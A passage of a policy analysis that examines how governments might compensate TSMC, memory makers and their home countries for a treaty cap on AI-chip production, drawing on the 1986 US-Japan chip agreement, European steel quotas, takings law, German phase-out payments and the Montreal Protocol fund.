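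A frozen industry does not have to pay for new fabs, though. If TSMC's output and costs would both double without the freeze, then at an elasticity of 1.5 it would make about $1.17 of profit per dollar of its old revenue either way. SK Hynix would make 13 percent less under the freeze than without it, because its costs are lower. Both figures assume that each company collects the whole price increase on what it sells.

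Assuming that prices would stay constant without a cap probably makes growth look more profitable than it would be. Memory is expensive in 2026 because it is scarce, and past shortages have ended when new fabs opened and prices fell. A memory maker worried about a glut at the end of the decade might profit from a freeze.

### How strongly buyers would react

In *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (1993), the economist Kenneth Flamm put the price elasticity of demand at 1.5 for one-megabit DRAMs, the newest widely used memory chips of the late 1980s. He noted that the few other published estimates were somewhat higher. If demand for AI chips is similarly elastic, cutting output would reduce their makers' revenue.

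AI chips may well be different, at least at first. A cloud company that has fixed its chip budget for the year buys fewer chips when the price rises and spends the same total, which is an elasticity of exactly 1. A developer that believes it is in a race may raise its budget, and then *e* is below 1. With more time, buyers can keep old chips longer, write more efficient software or design their own processors, and *e* rises. Memory makers sold more in 2026 at higher prices, which is evidence that demand grew but doesn't show how buyers respond to price.

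A company with a share *s* of the market can raise its revenue by cutting output on its own whenever *e* is below *s*, provided its rivals do not fill the gap. TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips is about 0.9, so if *e* were 0.5, it could earn more by making less. Instead, it is spending heavily to make more. Its managers may expect buyers to be more responsive to price than that over the life of a fab. They may also worry that a deliberate shortage would drive customers to Intel and Samsung, or bring in the competition authorities.

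### Who would collect the money

An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 20 percent cut in output would raise that price by about $17,600. At the illustrative defect rate used earlier, a wafer yields 28 working H100 dies, so the scarcity rent per wafer would be almost $500,000. By common industry estimates, TSMC charges less than $20,000 for such a wafer.

TSMC would therefore need only about 1 percent of the rent to make up for the wafers it no longer sold. If it held the quota, it could get that by raising its prices. If governments gave the quotas to chip designers instead, Nvidia could order a fifth fewer wafers and keep the whole rent. Taiwan would then lose a fifth of this business so that an American company could earn more.

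TSMC could gain even if the industry as a whole did not. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 20 percent cut in output adds about $5,000 to the price of each chip, and less than 4 percent of that increase would make up for TSMC's lost sales. But total accelerator revenue would fall by 7 percent, so Nvidia and the memory makers would have to absorb the loss.

A cap on high-bandwidth memory would favor SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, but it would not compensate TSMC for the accelerators it no longer made. The memory makers might also have to wait for higher prices, because they have already sold much of their future output. Under any fixed-price contract, the customer would keep the extra profit from scarcity until the contract expired.

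Governments could collect the rent by selling the quotas. If Taiwan auctioned permits to make accelerators, companies would bid up to the profit they expected the permits to bring, and Taipei could use the money to compensate its fabs and their suppliers. If Washington auctioned permits to import accelerators, the US Treasury would collect the money instead. The importing government likewise keeps the proceeds of a tariff, but when a country limits its own exports, its companies usually keep the gain.

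### The chip agreement of 1986

In the closest precedent for a cap on allied chips, Japanese companies kept the gain from higher prices. Douglas Irwin, an economist on the staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers at the time, reconstructs the politics in Washington in *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), while Flamm traces the prices and the Japanese companies' conduct.

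The dispute began during a slump in 1985 and 1986, when American memory makers lost $2 billion and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion, according to Tech Monitor. Most of the Americans stopped making DRAM. The American industry's trade association complained that Japan's market was closed to American companies, and Micron and others accused Japanese companies of dumping, which means selling abroad for less than a fair price. The Commerce Department then opened a dumping case, its first without a company's petition, and provisionally found that Japanese companies were selling the newer DRAMs about 40 percent too cheaply.

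Japan settled on 30 July 1986, when heavy duties were about to become final. Under the agreement, the Commerce Department set a minimum price each quarter for every Japanese company's DRAMs and EPROMs (another type of memory chip) sold in the United States. Japan also agreed to monitor export prices in other countries to prevent dumping there. In a secret side letter, Tokyo recognized the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years.

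Japan's trade ministry, MITI, could raise export prices only by holding back supply, although neither government had agreed to limit output. It slowed export licenses and issued forecasts that served as production targets. In February 1987 it advised companies to cut output by 10 percent, which it had no legal power to order.

Compliance was poor at first. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. Irwin repeats an estimate that a car trunk could hold about 25,000 chips, so a $2 difference per chip made a single trip worth $50,000. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American firm, was one of the least cooperative companies. The American trade association, which had demanded higher prices, accused MITI of creating artificial shortages.

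In March 1987, according to Irwin, the CIA lured sales agents of Oki, a Japanese chipmaker, into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts as evidence. In April President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His officials attributed $135 million of this to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in opening Japan's market. Apart from laptops, they chose goods that American shoppers could easily buy from other suppliers.

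Irwin calls this the first such retaliation against Japan since the war, and it worked. Japanese companies began to follow MITI's instructions more closely, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased to have the tariffs as an argument. Washington lifted $51 million of the tariffs in June and another $84 million in November, once it judged that the dumping had stopped. The other $165 million stayed until 1991.

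The European Community, forerunner of the EU, objected that the United States and Japan had raised prices for European buyers too. In 1988 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, found that Japan's monitoring of export prices to third countries broke the rules against quantitative restrictions. Japan stopped the monitoring.

### Prices, profits and the argument over their cause

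The price of a memory chip normally falls sharply after its introduction. Irwin reports that the price of the 256-kilobit DRAM instead rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Flamm reports a much larger jump on the American spot market, where prices roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988. The two figures are compatible because manufacturers sold 70 to 80 percent of chips in the United States directly to customers under long-term contracts, and spot prices swing much more than contract prices.

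Japanese companies made about $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit DRAMs in 1988 alone, according to market analysts whom Irwin cites. The two American companies still in the business also did well. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAMs supplied as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. Baldwin (1994) argues in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory makers, about 90 percent of which were Japanese. In his view, the agreement harmed American industry more than Japanese industry.

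Irwin attributes the price rise mainly to a boom in computer sales and to MITI's cutback, which by then had also held down investment in new capacity. Flamm is less willing to rank the causes. He thinks the companies may have misjudged demand and how many of their chips would work, the government's guidance may have restricted output and investment, or the companies may have jointly used their market power. He thinks any combination of these could explain the shortage.

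Flamm's own elasticity supports the view that MITI's 10 percent cut was not enough to explain the rise in chip prices. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 10 percent cut in output raises the price by only 7 percent, but the price of the 256-kilobit chip rose by 59 percent. For the cut alone to cause that increase, the elasticity would have to be about 0.23. Short-run demand may have been nearly that rigid, since a computer maker with orders to fill cannot leave out the memory. But the boom and the shortage of fabs probably caused most of the increase, and those matter more for a chip cap, which would restrict growth for years.

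Flamm finds that the history does not support American chipmakers' claim that Japanese companies had priced low to drive them out and were now profiting from it. When prices collapsed in 1981, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu each announced a freeze on extra production of the newest DRAM, but the freeze broke down after Oki and Mitsubishi soon announced increases. Japanese companies managed to limit output together only after politicians or officials stepped in to calm a trade dispute, as in 1982 and 1985.

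After 1989 the companies no longer seemed to need the officials to limit output. As demand weakened, several of them cut output even though prices were still well above the American minimum. An executive in Tokyo told Flamm that he did not cut prices to sell more because a rival would do the same. Another source described informal meetings, without officials, at which managers from the major companies had printouts of one another's output and capacity. These accounts come from a few interviews, and Flamm had no reliable data on profit margins to test them against.

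This history is partly encouraging for supporters of a chip cap. An allied government got its chipmakers to make fewer chips, and the companies liked the results enough to continue. But Japan's companies were losing money when the restraint began, and a 10 percent cut costs little when a fab has idle machines. Today's chipmakers are selling everything they can make.

### Who paid, and who got in

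Computer makers paid most of the cost. Irwin cites a rough calculation by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Ann Elliott that American buyers lost $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign chipmakers gained $835 million. Hufbauer and Elliott also estimated that the agreement added about 2,300 American chip jobs, so buyers lost more than $500,000 for each one. Arthur Denzau estimated that the agreement eliminated one job in computer manufacturing for every job it kept in DRAM production.

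Long-term supply prices in Japan hardly changed while foreign customers' prices soared, and Baldwin points out that this gave Japanese chip users an advantage over their foreign rivals. A cap on AI chips could have the same effect if the producing countries served their own data centers first. South Korea already has large data centers planned, and AI developers would have a reason to move there.

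American buyers took more than two years to organize. The chipmakers had their own trade association, with direct access to the negotiators, while the computer companies had only broader groups, which included chipmakers or Japanese members. After prices rose in 1988, the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a separate lobby, the Computer Systems Policy Project, which wanted to end the price floors. It reached a compromise with the chipmakers in October 1990, and the new agreement of June 1991 kept the 20 percent target and dropped the floors.

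The buyers of AI chips are among the largest companies in the world, and most of them are American. If Washington used higher prices to pay its allies, it would be moving money from its own technology companies to Taiwanese and Korean ones, and the American companies would probably object well before prices rose. Iran's sanctions relief had no such opponents, because the companies that traded with Iran gained customers. Higher chip prices would also hurt smaller buyers more than big ones. A university or hospital would have to bid for accelerators against companies with far larger budgets, and AI developers would pass some of their costs on to their users.

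Irwin says high prices also sped up the entry of three South Korean companies, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. By Flamm's figures, Korean producers' share of 64-kilobit DRAMs rose from 10 percent in 1986 to 45 percent in 1989, and their share of one-megabit chips rose from zero to 15 percent. Japanese companies' share of one-megabit chips fell from 99 to 60 percent. Some of this would have happened anyway, since latecomers usually catch up as a chip matures and Japanese companies were leaving the oldest type for newer ones. Even so, Samsung had become the world's largest DRAM maker by the time Irwin wrote.

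Newcomers reduce what a cap can pay. If the capped producers supply a share *s* of the market, and outsiders raise their output by *h* percent when the price goes up by 1 percent, the capped producers face an elasticity of:

[e + (1 − s) × h] ÷ s

If *e* is 0.5 and *h* is 1, the result is about 0.5 at Japan's 99 percent share of one-megabit chips in 1986, and holding back output is very profitable. At its 60 percent share in 1989, the result is 1.5, and holding back output loses revenue. EPROMs came under the same price floors, but American companies had never left that market, Japan's share was much lower, and prices did not rise sharply.

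A cap on AI chips would at first cover nearly all production, and a rival would need years and a great deal of money to match TSMC. But Samsung and other Korean chipmakers did something similar in memory chips within a few years, and Japan's high prices helped pay for it. China's chipmakers would have the same opportunity if the cap left them out.

### Europe's steel quotas

Western Europe openly limited its steel output by law at about the same time. In the late 1970s its mills had far more capacity than orders, and their prices were 15 to 20 percent below those in the United States and Japan. The European Commission, the EC's executive, tried voluntary limits from 1977, but prices kept falling. Article 58 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (EUR-Lex) allowed the Commission to impose production quotas when a fall in demand had caused a "manifest crisis" and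 the member governments, meeting in the Council, agreed. The Commission imposed quotas in October 1980, and they lasted until June 1988.

Each quarter, the Commission set a company's quota for each type of steel at its past output minus a percentage that depended on market conditions. This was simple, but it penalized companies that had just invested. Klöckner, a West German producer with a large modern mill in Bremen, complained that its quota left much of the mill idle. It exceeded its quota and fought the fines in the European Court of Justice, which largely upheld the system. TSMC, Samsung and Micron are all building fabs and would have similar complaints about a cap based on past output.

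The usual fine was at first 75 ECU (the EC's unit of account, which later became the euro) for each tonne above the quota. A British minister told Parliament that the Commission had fined two companies in the last quarter of 1980, then four, seven, nine and one in the quarters of 1981 (Hansard, 1983). The drop at the end may mean that companies had begun to comply, or only that some cases were unfinished. The Commission fined companies directly, without going through their governments, a power that no international body has over chipmakers.

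The quotas did not bring steelmakers anything like the memory profits of 1988. National governments went on subsidizing their own mills, which Howell, Noellert and colleagues describe as the most divisive issue of the crisis in *European Community*. Subsidized companies could keep open plants that their competitors thought should close. The Commission eventually allowed aid only in return for closures. It also got foreign suppliers to limit their exports to the EC, so steel users could not easily escape the higher prices by importing. Washington and Tokyo had no such arrangement with South Korea in 1986.

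Judging from figures in a Commission decision reproduced by Lexaris, output of steel beams, used mainly in construction, rose by less than 2 percent in 1987, the last full year of the quotas, and by almost 15 percent in 1988. Demand for steel was also recovering, so the end of the quotas can explain only part of the increase.

The beam makers colluded after the quotas ended. In 1994 the Commission fined them for it, including ECU 32 million for British Steel and ECU 11.2 million for Arbed of Luxembourg, according to a copy of the decision on LawPlayer. For most of the companies, the fines covered only what they had done after 30 June 1988, when the Commission's own limits on their output ended.

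In 2005 the memory makers Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million. A cap would require the same companies to limit output together, with the approval of governments that had fined them for fixing prices.

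## Direct payment: funds, buyouts, legal claims and security guarantees

Customers would compensate chipmakers through higher prices, but only if they kept buying. Governments could instead pay the companies from public funds, and in some cases courts might order them to. Iran had no private owners to compensate in 2015, because the state owned the centrifuges it switched off. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have private shareholders in many countries who can sue.

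### What owners could claim

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Scher and colleagues cite it when they explain how Washington could gather AI chips into monitored sites by seizing and paying for them. They don't apply it to their production limit, where it would probably help chipmakers much less.

American courts treat seizing a business differently from restricting it. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later made it cover one mine's losses. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close, to free miners and equipment for war work. The Court held in 1958 that the government owed the gold companies nothing, because it had never taken possession of their mines. In a 2015 case the Court made the government pay for raisins that growers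 had to hand over, though it accepted that a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much.

The closest American case comes from nuclear policy. Allied-General Nuclear Services built a plant in South Carolina in the 1970s to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In 1977 President Carter halted commercial reprocessing indefinitely to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons, and the plant never opened. The owners sued for compensation, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1988. Since they got no compensation for losing an entire plant to a nonproliferation policy, Micron would have a weak case if a cap left its fabs running at 90 percent of capacity.

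Japan's constitution requires just compensation when the state takes property for public use, and Japanese courts ask whether the owner has made a special sacrifice beyond what everyone must tolerate. South Korea's constitution also covers restrictions on property. In 1998 the country's Constitutional Court upheld building bans around cities in principle, but found that the legislature had to compensate owners left with no reasonable use of their land. Taiwan's constitution protects property without mentioning compensation, but its constitutional court has interpreted it as requiring compensation for special sacrifices. TSMC makes nearly all of Taiwan's advanced logic chips, so the government would struggle to present a cap as a general rule for the industry.

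German courts have already ruled on a similar dispute. A 2002 law gave each nuclear plant a fixed amount of electricity it could still generate before closing. Parliament added to these allowances in 2010, then withdrew the addition in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, and set a closing date for each plant. The utilities called this expropriation. *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit* (Wehrmann 2016) reported that the judges rejected that claim but found a partial breach of property rights. According to a later Bundestag bill, they found that companies deserved compensation for money they had invested between October 2010 and March 2011 in reliance on the 2010 addition, and for allotted electricity they could no longer generate at their own plants.

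Chipmakers could use both arguments. A company that built a fab because of South Korea's chip megaprojects, for example, could say it had relied on the government's support. Quotas could also become harder to cut once governments had issued them. If Taipei promised TSMC a certain output for ten years, reducing it in year four would look much like withdrawing allotted electricity. A government could avoid this by setting quotas one year at a time, but companies would then have trouble raising money for new fabs.

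Foreign shareholders can sometimes also take a government to international arbitration. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned utility, took Germany to the World Bank's center for investment disputes while the German lawsuits went on. South Korea's trade agreement with the United States lets American investors bring such claims, and in 2024 a tribunal awarded the American fund Mason about $32 million over the South Korean government's role in a merger of two Samsung affiliates. The same agreement makes it hard to treat an even-handed rule protecting public safety as expropriation. Foreign investors own around 70 percent of TSMC, but Taiwan appears to have no comparable treaty with the United States.

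Washington could avoid most of these claims by enforcing a cap through export controls on equipment. Taiwan would then not have restricted TSMC itself, and American courts have generally not treated the loss of a trade permit as a taking. The law would probably require governments to pay capped companies only a small part of their lost profits, and any larger payment would be made to secure the companies' cooperation.

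### What governments have paid producers to stop

Germany agreed to pay two companies up to €4.35 billion to close their plants that burn lignite, a soft and especially polluting coal. RWE would receive €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains why the European Commission allowed the aid. The plants were profitable, so the companies needed an incentive to close them, and the Commission wanted to be sure that Germany paid no more than necessary.

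Germany first compensates LEAG for the fixed costs of closing early, such as payments to workers and the extra cost of restoring the mines. It then compensates the company for lost profits when each plant closes, under a formula and within the overall ceiling, so it doesn't have to guess electricity prices in 2038.

RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023) lists five power plant units shut since 2020, and the company will receive its compensation in installments until 2030. RWE's payment stayed at €2.6 billion even after the government brought the final date forward from 2038 to 2030, presumably because carbon prices had made lignite less attractive. Agreeing on the terms was slow. The Commission opened its investigation in March 2021, and LEAG signed its final agreement on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters (2025).

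Germany also settled with the nuclear utilities in 2021, a decade after it had changed the law. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that parliament passed a law in 2018 offering up to €1 billion, which the Constitutional Court found inadequate in 2020. Under the settlement, summarized in the environment ministry's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, the state pays €33.22 for each megawatt-hour that a company could no longer generate. RWE lost 25.9 million megawatt-hours and received €860 million. Another €142.5 million covers investments that the change of policy had made worthless. The total came to about €2.43 billion, and in return the companies dropped every lawsuit, including Vattenfall's arbitration.

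Both German methods depend on information that would be unavailable under a chip cap. Other power stations kept running, so the parties could observe the price of electricity and estimate what a closed plant would have earned. A worldwide cap would change the price of AI chips, so nobody could observe what TSMC would have sold without it. TSMC might also be earning more per chip because of the cap.

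Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, rich countries pay into the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries stop using those chemicals. The fund has given $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*, or about $425,000 a project. Its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that only $175.2 million a year of this is new money from governments.

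Countries get this help for specific cuts with deadlines. Egypt, for example, currently plans to cut its use of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate, by 15 percent by 2029 and 22 percent by 2030. The fund has also occasionally bought out producers. In 1999 it approved $150 million for China to close its factories making chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying refrigerants, over about ten years. The parties to the protocol have since eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying substances it controls.

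That success cost little because substitutes existed. A refrigerator maker could switch to another gas and keep selling refrigerators, so the fund mostly had to cover the cost of switching. A chip cap is meant to leave AI developers with less computing power, so a good substitute for the accelerators would defeat its purpose.

Ecuador tried to raise money for leaving oil in the ground and failed. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave roughly 900 million barrels under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid $3.6 billion, which was about $4 a barrel and half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. By August 2013 it had received $13.3 million, or 0.37 percent of the target, according to *Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme* (2013), and Correa ended the plan. Amazon Watch, a campaign group, counted a further $116 million in pledges. The plan's chief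 fundraiser had claimed $336.8 million that April, a total that depended heavily on counting promises.

Martin and Scholz, in *Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT Initiative*, disagree somewhat about the cause. Martin stresses that Correa openly pursued drilling as a "Plan B" while asking for donations. Scholz, who worked at a German development institute, explains that Germany withdrew in 2010 because its development minister feared that other oil producers would demand the same treatment and saw no lasting guarantee that the oil would stay in the ground. He also objected that "we don't make payments for doing nothing." Scholz finds this objection unconvincing because the fund would have invested in forests and renewable energy, but she accepts that paying countries for the profits they forgo could lead to enormous bills.

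All of these objections would also apply to chips. If governments paid TSMC for chips it never made, Samsung and Intel would ask for the same. A fab can also return to full production much faster than an oil company can develop a new field. TSMC's expansion plans would serve as its Plan B, and it might even gain by announcing a larger expansion just before the talks, which would raise the profits it could claim to have lost.

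### The cost of freezing one company

A rough estimate for TSMC shows how large those profits could be. Suppose governments freeze its output at the 2026 level and pay it the operating profit it would have added by growing. If *P* is operating profit in 2026, *g* is the yearly growth the company would otherwise have had, and the freeze lasts *n* years, then:

payment = P × [(1 + g) + (1 + g)² + … + (1 + g)ⁿ − n]

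TSMC's operating profit in the third quarter was NT$876 billion, according to The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). The revenue and margins that TSMC (2026) reported give about NT$659 billion for the first quarter and NT$766 billion for the second. Its fourth-quarter forecast implies roughly NT$983 billion if its operating margin is 58 percent. The four quarters add up to a *P* of about NT$3.3 trillion, or $103 billion.

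| Yearly growth without a freeze | One-year freeze | Five-year freeze | Ten-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 billion | $83 billion | $330 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $177 billion | $780 billion |
| 20% | $21 billion | $405 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| 40% | $41 billion | $1.1 trillion | $9 trillion |

The calculation depends far more on the growth rate than on anything else. No company of TSMC's size could keep growing for ten years at its 2026 rate of roughly 40 percent, but Taiwan's negotiators could still defend 20 percent, and the paying governments could defend 5 percent by pointing to past slumps. Over five years, those two rates would produce claims more than $300 billion apart. If a halt lasted for decades, as MIRI's researchers think it might, the formula would no longer be useful.

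Several corrections would lower the payment. A frozen company can return to its shareholders the money it would have spent on new fabs. If TSMC returned $40 billion a year and shareholders earned 10 percent on it elsewhere, their gains would be about $60 billion over five years, a third of the payment calculated at 10 percent growth. A cap on AI chips would also leave the rest of TSMC's business free to grow, but this would not save much, because high-performance computing supplied about four-fifths of its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Higher chip prices could offset more of the loss if the extra revenue went to TSMC rather than Nvidia.

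The payment would also be much smaller if it compensated Taiwan's government instead of the company. TSMC paid about 16 percent of its third-quarter profit in tax, and the government owns about 6 percent of its shares, so the treasury would lose only about $38 billion of the $177 billion in lost profit. Most of the rest would belong to foreign shareholders, many of them American. A fund that compensated TSMC in full would therefore spend most of its money on people outside Taiwan, while Taiwanese suppliers and workers would still need separate help.

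Even the smaller sum is far larger than any payment in the precedents. TSMC makes about $283 million in operating profit a day, so it earns as much as the Multilateral Fund's yearly contributions in about 15 hours, and as much as the fund has granted since 1991 in 16 days. The lignite deal equals about 17 days of TSMC's profit, and Ecuador's $13.3 million equals a little over an hour.

Rich governments could still afford to pay $177 billion over five years, which is about $35 billion a year, or half a percent of US federal spending. But that would cover only TSMC, and the memory makers earned even more in the third quarter. If the four large chipmakers kept up that quarter's profits for a year, compensating them for one lost year of 10 percent growth would cost about $86 billion.

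The United States has paid allied chipmakers before, mostly to expand. The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona fabs. The law barred recipients from substantially expanding their advanced production in China for ten years and let the government take the money back if they did. This shows that allied chipmakers will accept a limit on capacity in return for money, at least when the limit applies to one country and the money also pays for a new fab elsewhere.

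### Payment in security, orders and computing power

Governments can also offer things that cost them less than cash payments. Scher and colleagues expect that benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage countries to join. Taiwan might value a firm American promise to defend it more than any fund. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supply defensive weapons and to keep the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but it does not oblige the United States to fight.

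A formal defense treaty with Taiwan would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. It would also antagonize China, which the MIRI draft makes a founding member of the agreement with a veto over the council's decisions. Of the inducements Washington could offer Taiwan, a treaty would be the most likely to make China walk away from the agreement.

Ukraine's experience would make Taipei wary of security promises and lead it to prefer compensation in goods. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, Russia supplied fuel for its power reactors, and Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect its borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

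The United States cannot withdraw weapons already in Taiwan, but deliveries have been slow. By outside estimates, Taiwan was still waiting for around $20 billion of American arms in 2025. Taipei could reasonably make each cut in chip output depend on a delivery. Taiwan would also keep its fabs, so TSMC could return to full production if the United States broke its word, whereas Ukraine could not get its warheads back.

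South Korea already has a defense treaty and American troops, so another security guarantee would add little. It has shown more interest in nuclear technology. In November 2025, Washington cautiously supported civilian enrichment in South Korea and approved its plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Permission to enrich uranium would be lasting compensation, because South Korea would own the plant and its engineers would know how to run it. But to get a limit on chips, the United States would be loosening the kind of limit it had spent years trying to impose on Iran.

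Guaranteed purchases have worked before. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russia's weapons-grade uranium. Deliveries continued until 2013, despite several disputes over price, and Russia earned about $17 billion. The American buyer resold the fuel to power companies, so taxpayers paid little of this. A similar contract for chips could oblige governments to buy a capped company's output at a minimum price. This would not help SK Hynix or Micron while they can sell everything they make, but it would protect them if memory prices collapsed, as they have many times, and they could enforce the contract in court. Governments would pay little while prices were high but a great deal once they fell below the minimum.

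Access to computing power would appeal most to countries that make no AI chips. The MIRI draft would normally allow sales within the group and refuse sales to outsiders. Taiwan and South Korea produce the hardware themselves, though South Korea does value a secure supply of finished accelerators. In October 2025 Nvidia promised to provide more than 260,000 of them to South Korea's government and companies. Under a cap, Seoul could ask for a guaranteed share of the smaller supply. But the draft would also allow verification through remote switches, which the council could use to disable chips if it could not confirm how they were being used. Washington and Beijing could therefore turn off the chips that South Korea received as compensation.

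Support for other kinds of chips could be the cheapest way to compensate TSMC, because it earns about as much from a phone wafer as from an accelerator wafer made with the same process. Suppose a cap freed 10,000 wafers a month, enough for more than 3 million H100s a year at the defect rate used earlier. If phone and car companies would buy these wafers only at 30 percent below an illustrative price of $18,000 each, subsidizing the discount would cost about $650 million a year, or less than $200 for each H100 not made. TSMC would also lose some packaging work.

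This would work only until the other customers had all the chips they wanted, and they could hardly fill the fabs that TSMC is building for AI. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would also restrict research on better ways of making AI-relevant chips, and phone makers buy the newest processes because those processes keep improving. Unless the rules exempted this research, TSMC would lose much of its sales to Apple as well as its sales to Nvidia. TSMC would also depend on a subsidy that lawmakers had to renew every year.

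### Whether a convinced government would need paying

Scher and colleagues put little weight on payment. They expect other countries to join once they better understand AI's risks and conclude that coordination is necessary, and mention benefits and sanctions as supplements. Their view is reasonable if a government believes that superintelligence could kill everyone. Iran was asked to give up something it did not consider dangerous, whereas a chip cap would protect Taiwan's own citizens.

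A simple calculation supports them. If each of Taiwan's 23 million lives is worth $5 million, a common order of magnitude in cost-benefit studies, the population is worth about $115 trillion. A five-year freeze costing $177 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.15 percentage points. MIRI's researchers think the risk is far higher. Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction, or that a cap would prevent it, would put the gain at close to zero.

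In the ozone case, however, China and India still wanted money after the science was widely accepted. They stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until the other parties agreed in 1990 to create the fund, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could make a similar argument about the American companies building the most advanced AI. But all three are rich, and rich countries joined the protocol without payment and financed the fund.

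Governments may also agree with the goal but wait for others to bear the cost. Taiwan would find this difficult, since a cap on logic chips that excluded TSMC would achieve almost nothing. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron compete in the same market, so South Korea and the United States would each gain if the other's companies cut back first.

Ecuador had earlier asked for money to stop drilling in the Yasuní field, but in an August 2023 referendum about 59 percent of voters chose to end it with no payment from abroad. A state company ran the wells, so the country had no private owners to compensate. Germany's government was just as sure that it wanted to end nuclear power, but it still had to pay its utilities €2.43 billion.

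## Who has to agree: one government, or several governments, their firms and China

A cap on chipmaking would need several governments to accept it at about the same time, even if someone offered every chipmaking country enough money. Under the 2015 deal, only Iran had to limit its production, and its government owned the enrichment plants.

### One owner or many

The state's Atomic Energy Organization of Iran ran Natanz and Fordow, and the Supreme Leader had final authority over the program. Once he accepted the 2015 nuclear deal, no shareholder or customer could block it. President Obama treated the deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty, and Congress gave itself time to review it. In the Senate, 58 members voted to bring a resolution rejecting the deal to a final vote, two short of the 60 needed.

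Private investors own most of the chip industry. Foreigners hold most of TSMC and roughly half of Samsung and SK Hynix. South Korea's national pension fund is a large shareholder in both Korean companies, so a cap that cut their profits would reduce the country's retirement savings. Directors who voluntarily made fewer chips would probably face shareholder lawsuits, so they would want a law requiring the cut.

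Capping allied chip production would require several legislatures to pass laws. The US executive branch can refuse an export license on its own, but ordering Micron to make less memory at home would probably take an act of Congress. Opposition parties hold a majority in Taiwan's legislature, and South Korea's parliament was slow to ratify even an ordinary trade pact.

Each legislature would also have a reason to wait for the others to cut first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 guards against this by taking effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force.

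### Limits on both sides

The six countries that negotiated with Iran accepted no limits on their own enrichment. Russia has more than two-fifths of the world's enrichment capacity, and China, France, Germany and the United Kingdom host most of the rest. Five of the six also had nuclear weapons. Iran accepted this unequal arrangement partly because its limits would expire.

A worldwide chip cap would bind the governments that proposed it. The United States would have to limit Micron, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fabs, and China would have to limit Huawei's suppliers. That would make the cap easier to defend as fair, but the United States would bear losses at home, whereas it lost little by lifting sanctions on Iran.

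Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would also give up the most. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks, and the ban on large training runs would mainly affect American and Chinese developers. Taiwan therefore could not claim that it alone was making sacrifices. But the United States and China would be giving up work that they had concluded was dangerous, while Taiwan and South Korea would also lose sales of chips for uses that count as safe under the draft.

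### A council of two

The draft's Executive Council, which could set the production limit, would begin with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. Taiwan would supply most of the chips and South Korea would supply memory, but neither would have a vote. The Council could invite other countries to join its discussions.

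Scher and colleagues give several reasons for starting with so few members. No agreement could work without the two leading AI powers. A council that needs few signatures can also change the rules quickly, which matters when a new training method could make the old limits useless. The United States and China don't trust each other, so each wants to be able to block the other. The draft leaves room for more members, including states with "specific leverage over AI development", a description that fits Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands well. Scher and colleagues leave negotiators to decide who joins. The Council's members would pay the agreement's regular budget.

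The producers would probably object most to three powers that the Council would hold besides the production limit:

- It could amend the agreement by consensus of its own members. Other countries could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. South Korea's parliament could therefore ratify one text and find itself bound by another.
- It would have to approve every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even within one country. China could block a Dutch machine bound for Taiwan or an American one bound for Micron's plant in Idaho, and Washington could do the same to China's fabs.
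- It would oversee the removal or disabling of a departing country's chipmaking equipment, so South Korea could not leave without losing its largest export industry.

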